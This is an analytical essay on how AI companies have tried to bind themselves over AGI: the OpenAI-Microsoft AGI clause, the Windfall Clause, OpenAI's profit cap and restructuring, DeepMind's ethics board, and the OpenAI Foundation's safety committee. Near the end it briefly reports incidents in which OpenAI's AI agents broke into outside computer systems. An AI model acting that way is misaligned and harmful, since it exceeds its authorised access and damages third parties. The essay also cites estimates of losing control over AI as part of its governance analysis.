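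On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's new funding round and its partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, prompted the statement. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not go to court.

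The terms lasted two more months, until OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment on April 27 under which its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Foley both concluded from the quoted phrase that the clause was gone, and GeekWire later reported that the companies had removed it.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
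|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; rights run through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, until AGI | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

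The April announcement leaves out the research methods, so outsiders do not know whether Microsoft's rights to them still end in 2030.

In the main exchange, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from those it resold, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft were capped at $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after about $190 billion of revenue, compared with the little over $20 billion it took in during 2025.

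Each company seems to have given up something that its own chief executive's forecast made valuable. Altman expected AGI soon, and under the October terms early verification of AGI would have ended the payments to Microsoft before 2030. Nadella doubted that AGI was near, so he might have expected the payments to continue well past 2030. Both still accepted a fixed end date for the payments. They may have been less confident in their forecasts than they sounded, or cared more about the rest of the deal.

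A fixed date also benefited both companies, whatever they believed about AGI. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters noted that the cap could strengthen its case to investors. A company that owes a fixed percentage until 2030 is much easier to value than one whose largest partner may lose its rights whenever a panel of unnamed experts reaches a decision. Microsoft would share in any gain as a large shareholder. It also depended on OpenAI as a customer, whose commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, according to Foley.

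A date is also much harder to argue about. The Daily Star's column observed that other industries had learned not to combine vague agreements with large sums of money, citing catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose money if a stated disaster happens, so the contracts usually define the disaster precisely, for instance as an earthquake above a certain magnitude in a certain area. OpenAI and Microsoft could have tried to write an equally precise trigger for AGI. But neither party to a catastrophe bond controls the magnitude of an earthquake, whereas OpenAI decided what to build and when to declare that it was AGI. Either company could also have disputed the result for years, with billions of dollars at stake.

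### Who had a say

The clause shows that a promise about AGI can be binding. Each company could have sued the other for a breach, and neither could change the terms alone. Microsoft took the risk that OpenAI would declare it had reached AGI seriously enough to bargain over it for months. Few other promises about AGI have already affected a company's behaviour as much.

People who did not sign a contract usually cannot enforce it or stop the signatories from amending it, so the AGI clause could protect the public only while at least one of OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to keep it. By April 2026, both preferred to drop it. Companies commonly renegotiate contracts in this way, and nothing suggests that either company broke the contract.

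Only the nonprofit's board could decide that OpenAI had reached AGI, which made it the closest thing the public had to a representative. But the board was poorly placed to resist Microsoft. When OpenAI was rebuilding the board after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, Altman and others asked Nadella what he thought of possible directors. He objected to two, and one person he suggested later joined, though he testified that the board could have ignored him. In 2025 the board also had a strong reason to compromise, because OpenAI needed the restructuring to get its funding. OpenAI discussed the restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year, but it did not mention any regulator when it announced the April amendment.

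One can reasonably argue that the public lost little in April. The clause would have taken AGI away from Microsoft without giving it to anyone else, and OpenAI would have decided what to do with it. The restructuring had also given Microsoft ordinary shares in OpenAI with no limit on their returns, so Microsoft would have profited from AGI even if its licence had ended. A non-exclusive licence arguably spreads access more widely than the exclusive one it replaced.

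The more important loss came in October 2025 and concerned control more than money. Under the 2019 terms, if OpenAI's nonprofit board thought an AGI was too dangerous to sell, it could have withheld it and owed Microsoft nothing. Under the current terms, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032 however capable they become, and nobody outside the companies knows what the "appropriate safety guardrails" of October 2025 require or whether they still apply. The original contract's definition of AGI became public only in May 2026, as a trial exhibit, a few weeks after the companies had dropped the clause.

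## Promises to share extreme profits

The contract with Microsoft depended on a definition of AGI that was very hard to apply. A promise to share profits can avoid that difficulty because its trigger can be a sum of money that accountants already measure.

The most detailed proposal for sharing extreme profits is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. A company that signs it agrees by contract to donate part of its profits in any year when they are enormous relative to the world economy. OpenAI took a different approach in 2019 by limiting what its investors could earn, but it removed the limit in 2025.

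### How the clause sets the amount

The clause compares a company's annual pre-tax profit with gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues gave an example schedule with four brackets. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

In April 2026 the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* put world output for the year at about $126.3 trillion. The table uses that figure to convert the brackets into dollars and applies them to a company that earns $3 trillion, about 2.4% of world output.

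| Profit as a share of world product | Profit in 2026 | Rate | Owed on $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% | $11.4 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% | $347.4 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe about $359 billion for the year, or 12% of its profit.

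O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket, where they considered a windfall to begin. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1% bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of world product and would have owed nothing. A typical large American company already gives away around 1% of its profits, so the 1% bracket would require little more than ordinary corporate charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate, so a company paying it would in effect pay a second tax.

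The small payments in the 1% bracket have a legal purpose. A company that has paid for several years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract. Early payments would also let the recipients practice spending the money while the sums are modest. At today's world output, a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe about $740 million.

The brackets also rise with world output, so if AI doubled that output, a company with the same $3 trillion profit would owe only about $118 billion. This is deliberate, since a given profit is less extraordinary in a richer world. But people who lost their jobs while the economy doubled might need just as much help, and they would have to rely on governments becoming more generous.

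### Whether directors may sign, and what it costs them

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors' duty to act in the company's interests does not rule out giving away $359 billion a year, at least under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business judgement about donations if the gift is reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, they look at the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which was 10% of taxable income. In the one Delaware case on the point, the court approved a museum gift that one side valued at 7% of the company's income and the other at 15% to 17%.

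The company in the example would go over the 10% guide. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors signed it. They compare it to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that turned out to be worth more than $5.3 billion. That would have been an absurd salary for the head of a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

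This argument is weaker for a company that may be close to a windfall, because the estimate of about $650 million assumed a windfall that was unlikely and decades away. Suppose a leading AI company has a 10% chance of earning $3 trillion a year from 2031 onwards. With the same method and discount rate, the expected cost of signing in 2026 would be about $210 billion. Directors could hardly approve that as routine charity. O'Keefe and colleagues called their project time-sensitive because they expected a company with a clear prospect of a windfall to be less willing to sign.

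OpenAI and Anthropic may have more freedom than most companies to pledge their profits. Both are public benefit corporations, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That should make a large pledge easier to defend in court, though investors would be no easier to persuade.

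O'Keefe and colleagues expected a signatory to find recruitment easier, and cited a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. They also thought governments would be less likely to seize or heavily tax a company that had already agreed to share extreme profits.

Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, once acted on a fear of this kind. It made so much money from the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

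### Objections to the clause

Investors have a reason to prefer companies that have not signed the clause, since they would keep more of the profits. That could put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage in a race to build AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could promise shares instead of cash, then raise money by selling new investors preferred shares, which would have first claim on the windfall. This would protect the new investors, but every such sale would put more people ahead of the public, and AI companies raise so much money that the public's claim could shrink a great deal. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

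Companies might also try to avoid sharing their profits by moving them to affiliates or paying them out as dividends. The clause could cover affiliates by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. A company could not lawfully empty its accounts through dividends, because it must allow for its debts before it pays shareholders, and a binding pledge would be a debt.

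A company might also try to avoid the clause by selling its AI to a company that never signed. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion to whoever owns it, and the clause would take two-thirds, leaving the shareholders $1 trillion. If they sold it for $2 trillion, the proceeds would also count as profit, so if the clause took two-thirds of those too, the shareholders would keep less than $700 billion. They should therefore hold out for the full $3 trillion, and at that price the public would receive as much as it would have without the sale.

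These replies work for reported profits. They do less about a company that spends all its revenue on computing power for the next model, and so could transform the economy while reporting a loss. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that a clause could instead use a company's market value, which managers cannot easily push down without upsetting shareholders, but then a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit. Market value still seems the better basis for AI companies, because they can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars long before they are profitable, and they could pay in shares.

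Many people would prefer a tax. Elected governments have a better claim to decide who gets the money, and a tax is harder for companies to escape than a promise. O'Keefe and colleagues largely agree, and say the clause should not stop any government from taxing a windfall. They suggest that an independent body could release a company from its pledge if a good enough tax replaced it.

The best argument in "The Windfall Clause" for having the clause as well as a tax is that the clause could direct money to people in other countries. If an American company earned the windfall, an American tax on it would mostly benefit Americans, and people in poorer countries would get little. The paper also points out that a company with a windfall could afford to lobby against any new tax, but such a company could also fight the contract in court. One remedy the paper proposes is to give the recipients access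 to any AI that would help the company win the lawsuit.

Who should spend the money is the least settled question. O'Keefe and colleagues list several ways to make the spending legitimate, such as electing some of the people in charge or letting members of the public sue over mismanagement. They also suggest letting companies influence the spending, to make them more willing to sign. These ideas conflict, because a company that can direct hundreds of billions of dollars in donations keeps much of the political power that the clause is meant to spread. The company also keeps control of the AI itself, whoever spends the money. After considering all this, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that they were "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the clause.

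### Whether a pledge would make AI development safer

Bova and colleagues asked whether a windfall clause, besides sharing money, could give companies less reason to cut corners on safety. They started from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several firms race to build transformative AI. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing.

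A firm's choice of safety level depends partly on its *enmity*, which measures how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. At an enmity of 0, the firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

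Under the clause, the winner donates a fixed share of the prize. Losing becomes less painful because part of the prize goes to causes the losers also value to some extent, so the firms have less reason to sacrifice safety to win. The size of the effect depends on *donation enmity*, which is 0.3 if firms value a donated dollar at 70% of a dollar they keep. If *p* is the share pledged and *d* is the donation enmity, the clause multiplies the firms' enmity towards each other by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *pd*), and the prize is worth 1 − *pd* to the winner instead of 1.

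Here is what those formulas give for the same race, with a donation enmity of 0.3:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Expected value to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 12% | 44% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.58 |
| 68.2% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 |

The winner does best by pledging to give away about two-thirds of the prize, because this leaves it with less but removes the risk of losing everything. Pledging more would give up money without making anyone safer.

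The 12% row shows the share that the company with a $3 trillion profit would owe under the illustrative schedule. In this example, sharing that much hardly improves safety. A clause may therefore raise a useful amount of money but share much too little profit to change how firms race, though the figures would differ in a race with a larger lead or less enmity.

Bova and colleagues also worked out when firms would want to join. In a typical two-firm race, where neither yet knows who is ahead, both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. With five firms, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.67. More competitors make the race more dangerous, so the firms will accept causes they like less in exchange for safety. Once the firms know their capabilities, the limit is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the safety level without a clause, or about 0.71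 in the example above.

The clause can leave firms worse off in several situations:

- The firms may dislike the causes too much. With a donation enmity of 0.8, a 50% pledge in the example raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 40% to 48%, but cuts the expected value to the winner from 0.40 to 0.29. The leading firm would refuse to sign.
- The leader may be so far ahead that it would have been fully safe anyway. It then pays for a benefit it already had.
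- A pledge made early may turn out to be larger than necessary, as in the last row of the table. The winner would still prefer it to no clause, but would want to renegotiate it.

Bova and colleagues advise policymakers against making the race more dangerous to get firms to sign a profit-sharing clause. Firms are keener to sign when the race is more dangerous, but if the negotiations failed, the added danger would remain and there would be no clause.

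The model also makes strong assumptions: there is one winner, a disaster harms all the firms equally, and the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. The last condition removes investors' reason to favour firms that have not signed, but it lets a single firm block the whole arrangement.

The model's most important assumption is that the winner pays. The finding that firms rarely want to withdraw applies while they are still racing and the pledge still protects them. Once a firm has won and avoided disaster, paying is only a cost. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If the other firms expect during the race that the winner will avoid paying, the pledge will not make losing more acceptable to them, so it will not make the race safer. The model is a good argument for finding a way to enforce the clause, but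 it cannot replace enforcement.

### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

No AI company appears to have adopted a windfall clause, even though OpenAI helped fund the 2020 proposal. The nearest thing was OpenAI's own profit cap, which O'Keefe and colleagues treat as a related design that limits what investors receive rather than what the company earns. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their money. Once investors had reached their caps, which might take decades, the nonprofit would get everything else, a far larger share than the 20% or 50% in the illustrative schedule.

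OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring replaced capped returns with ordinary shares. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's new stake at around $135 billion, so on the first day its shares were worth more than the $92 billion maximum return it was originally allowed.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which is a right to more shares. OpenAI said the warrant would give the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but did not say how much.

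Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, argued for the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit would have "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps. This is an advantage because the nonprofit could then fund research on how to prepare for AGI.

To illustrate what the nonprofit gave up, suppose OpenAI's owners eventually share out a fixed total, and investors are paid first, up to the cap. Their combined entitlement would start at $275 billion, the figure Musk's expert witness gave, and ten annual increases would raise it to about $1.7 trillion.

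| Total shared out | Nonprofit's share, original cap | Nonprofit's share, cap after ten increases | Foundation's 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $8.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any warrant shares |

The new arrangement is better for the Foundation if the total is less than about $370 billion, or $2.3 trillion if the cap has risen for ten years. Above that, the old one is better. At $10 trillion, the warrant would have to bring the Foundation's stake to more than 80% of the company to match the old arrangement. The Foundation's 26% stake will also shrink if OpenAI issues new shares to other investors.

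But the cap was already weakening. After twenty annual increases, investors would be entitled to more than $10 trillion, and the nonprofit would get nothing even in the second row. The old promise was valuable mainly if OpenAI became extremely profitable soon.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profit in a company worth well over $500 billion, and should not have accepted so much less. The strength of this argument depends on how likely an extreme outcome was. If OpenAI had a 5% chance of being worth $10 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value would be $500 billion, and the nonprofit's claim under the original cap would account for about $485 billion of that. If OpenAI were instead certain to be worth $500 billion, the claim would be worth $225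 billion, which is still well above the $130 billion the nonprofit accepted.

The comparison is a little unfair to the new deal, because OpenAI might not have been worth $500 billion if it had kept the cap. Some investors had made their funding conditional on the restructuring. Still, people had wanted a cap because of the small chance that one company would end up with a large part of the world's wealth, and if that happens, the public is now likely to receive much less.

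The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 shows $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave out about $41 million in grants that year. The restructuring had closed only two months before the year ended, and the Foundation has since hired more staff. Transformer reported that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it may have to sell some to spend that much, and each sale would reduce the public's share of any later windfall.

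### Founders' pledges and a stake for the government

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. The pledge is personal, so it covers only their own shares and doesn't bind Anthropic or its other shareholders. If the founders of a company worth $10 trillion together owned a tenth of it and gave away four-fifths of that, they would donate $800 billion to causes they chose. That is more than twice what the company in the earlier example would owe in a year, but investors and staff who had promised nothing would still hold $9 trillion.

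O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, a non-binding commitment by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth, with the Founders Pledge, which binds entrepreneurs to give a percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares. Google also made a pledge as a company. When it went public in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it followed through the next year. The share was small, but Google promised it before knowing how large its profits would be.

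In July 2026, OpenAI was discussing whether to give the US government a 5% stake before its planned IPO, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). A stake's value rises with the company's, so nobody has to decide whether a windfall has occurred. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the stake would be worth $500 billion. But the money would go to one government, while the Windfall Clause was meant to benefit people everywhere. The government would also profit from the success of a company it may need to restrain.

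OpenAI had not promised the stake at that point, and talks about a gift do not commit a company to making it. A company also makes no commitment when it recommends that governments tax AI profits or set up a public wealth fund. The advice may be sincere and even influential, but the company owes nothing until a legislature acts, and it can lobby over the rate in the meantime.

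## Placing AGI under a non-commercial board: DeepMind and OpenAI

A company that shares its profits still controls the AI that generates them. DeepMind and OpenAI each tried to go further by putting any AGI they built under a board that did not answer to investors. DeepMind's attempt failed in 2021. OpenAI's nonprofit lost the right to govern AGI in October 2025, but it can still block a dangerous release.

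### DeepMind's ethics board

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AGI, for more than $600 million. DeepMind pushed for an ethics board, which would "devise rules for how Google can and can't use the technology", according to an early report quoted in the forum thread *has someone had a polite word with them*. The commenter who quoted the report expected the board to deal with privacy and other everyday problems. But 9to5Google, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis was setting it up to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI.

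The Economist's magazine 1843 described a much more powerful board in 2019. It reported that an agreement with Google would put any AGI DeepMind created under the ethics board's control. According to Futurism's summary of the article, Hassabis and his original team controlled this board, not Google. If so, Google had agreed not to control any AGI that came from the research it was paying for.

Neither company published the agreement or named the board's members. Outsiders don't know how the agreement defined AGI, who would decide whether DeepMind had built it, whether Google could cancel the arrangement, or whether the board ever made a decision.

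A board run by DeepMind's founders would have been independent of Google, but not necessarily impartial. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, said the "classic criticism" of him is that he is so consumed with winning the race to build AI that it distorts DeepMind's mission. A founder with no interest in Google's share price could still be reluctant to halt his life's work.

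The founders apparently wanted more independence than the board gave them. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards separating DeepMind from Google. For three years, lawyers and bankers pressed Google to agree. DeepMind lost £477 million (roughly $600 million) in 2019, according to its accounts, and at that rate the pledge would have lasted less than two years. DeepMind would also have had to find another source of computing power.

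Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

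If 1843's account was right, that nearly reversed the original arrangement. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the new board replaced the old one or whether the agreement about AGI is still in force. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and the combined group now builds Google's Gemini models. DeepMind's founders had little leverage throughout, since Google owned the company and paid for its staff and computers. Their main threat was to quit, but the technology would have stayed with Google.

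### OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit started from a stronger position because it controlled the company that built the models, and its board had the authority to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Altman told the US Senate in written testimony in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The board could have kept an AGI off the market, decided who could use it, or dismissed a chief executive who disagreed.

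Six months later, on November 17, 2023, four of the board's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Investors considered suing the directors, according to a Reuters report that Not For Private Gain cites. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

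No court overruled the directors, and they could have refused to take Altman back. But they would then have controlled a company with valuable models and almost nobody to work on them. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the departing staff could have continued much of their work there, outside the nonprofit's control. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt.

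The crisis was an imperfect test of how a board would fare if it tried to withhold an AGI. The directors had dismissed a popular leader rather than halted a dangerous model, and they explained so little that employees had no good reason to side with them. More staff might stay if the board could show them evidence of danger. But OpenAI's employees now own much more valuable shares, and a rival would pay even more for a team that had just built AGI. The episode is strong evidence that a board cannot keep control of an AI company once most of its staff are willing to leave, but weaker evidence about what would make them leave.

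The crisis also weakened the nonprofit in the longer run. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traced the company's restructuring effort to Altman's removal and return. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, even though the nonprofit formally held control.

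### What the 2025 restructuring left to the Foundation

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed that a public benefit corporation would run the business while the nonprofit funded charitable work in areas such as health care and education. It had a financial reason to hurry, because investors had put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

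OpenAI's recapitalization plan met resistance from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta of California. Under pressure from them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. California's memorandum with OpenAI is dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued her decision not to object the next day, as announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

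The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has more control over the company than its 26% stake suggests, though Gioino wrote that it had "ceded 74% control". The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, or to issue most new shares that would carry a vote on directors.

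Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, the holders of at least 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. Microsoft holds 27% of all shares, so the vote would fail without its support. The Foundation would appoint any replacements.

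This protection will weaken as OpenAI issues new shares. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation as $852 billion. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, holders of about 78% of the other shares could remove a director.

The Foundation could also give up its control voluntarily, since the California Attorney General's memorandum leaves it to the Foundation's board to decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares. The attorney general would get advance notice of a change of control but has no veto under the memorandum. To block one, he would probably have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duty to the public.

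### What the Safety and Security Committee can halt

The Foundation's most direct power over AI models belongs to its board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but cannot be a member of it.

The committee can order the company to make a model safer and can halt its release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions.

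If the committee blocked a model that could earn $50 billion a year, the company's directors would not be allowed to consider the lost revenue. Every committee decision counts as a safety and security issue, and on those issues the directors must consider only the mission. If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could replace the directors or try to enforce the contract.

The committee's power over a model that the company does not plan to release is less clear. Both attorneys general refer to halting "the release of models or AI systems", and neither mentions halting a training run or stopping staff from using a model internally. The committee does oversee "model development", so it could argue that its power to require safety measures covers training and internal use. This matters because a company could use an AGI internally to build its successors long before asking to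 release it. A resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 describes the committee's powers in full, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the restructuring.

The duty to consider only the mission also depends on what the mission is. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions in the nonprofit's tax filings. Every version from 2016 to 2023 mentioned safety in some form. In the filing for 2024, OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", removing the references to safety and a phrase about being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

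According to Gioino, Tufts University professor Alnoor Ebrahim, who first noticed the change, said it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". Jennings's office still describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

Ebrahim's criticism seems right about hard cases. A director could believe that releasing a risky model quickly would benefit humanity, perhaps because it would speed up medical research. The rule prevents that director from considering shareholders' profits, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

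### What the nonprofit lost

Not For Private Gain compared the nonprofit's rights under OpenAI's old structure, the structure it first proposed, and the one it adopted. The table summarizes the parts about control.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission takes priority over profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
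| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | None | Safety and security approvals, and the choice of directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | None | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 agreed requirements |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes |

The outcome is much better for the public than the 2024 proposal, and Not For Private Gain credited the attorneys general for this. It even suggested that their oversight might become more active in practice, although it now covers less. Senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

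The nonprofit's biggest loss is the right to govern AGI. If OpenAI builds an AGI that passes every safety test, someone still has to decide how much to charge for it, whether to reserve some of its capacity for public projects, and which customers to serve first when computing power is scarce. Under the old structure, the nonprofit could have made those decisions. Now the company's directors make them, and they can weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests. The Foundation can replace the directors if it disagrees, but that is a slow and drastic way to change a decision about pricing.

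Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as another example of a decision outside the safety rule. The company's directors could consider shareholders' profits when deciding whether to oppose a law that would regulate AGI.

OpenAI rejected much of the criticism of its plans. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that a coalition of its critics was spreading "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. OpenAI's main defence of the final structure is that the nonprofit keeps control of the company and gains far more resources. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

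OpenAI's old nonprofit was arguably not ready to govern AGI. It had broad legal authority but little money of its own, and it lost its one major confrontation with the company's staff and investors. A richer Foundation with narrower powers might achieve more.

But money cannot replace the authority to decide what happens to an AGI. The OpenAI Foundation describes its priority programmes as areas for grants, such as curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. These grants could do a great deal of good, but any large foundation could make them, whereas only OpenAI's nonprofit could have decided how OpenAI would use its AGI. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that this right might have been difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, which helps explain why OpenAI gave it up.

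Some critics doubt that the nonprofit's remaining control means much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The old board arguably tried to do so in November 2023, but its failure supports his conclusion.

Not For Private Gain warned that if directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to appoint directors would mostly protect those directors from outside shareholders. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Such powers could still be useful to the public, but OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to want them.

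### The first year under the new terms

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who was not also a director of the company. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add at least one more. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee.

If Kolter and Christiano are the two Foundation directors without a seat on the company's board, OpenAI has met Delaware's requirement. California's requirement is slightly different. It calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair. "Current" could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano. Either way, the company's directors still hold a large majority on the Foundation board that is supposed to supervise them.

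In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said he was encouraged by how seriously the other members of the committee, the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking these issues.

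He was appointed shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and after several incidents in which its AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The committee has the final say over such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

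There is no public sign that the committee has ever halted a release. It may have been too lenient, it may have required changes in private, or OpenAI may have held models back because it expected an objection. Christiano wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders have very little evidence of that kind about how the committee uses its power. As a remedy, Not For Private Gain suggested in 2025 that the attorneys general require written records of the committee's reasons for important decisions at the time it makes them.

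### What a real handover would require

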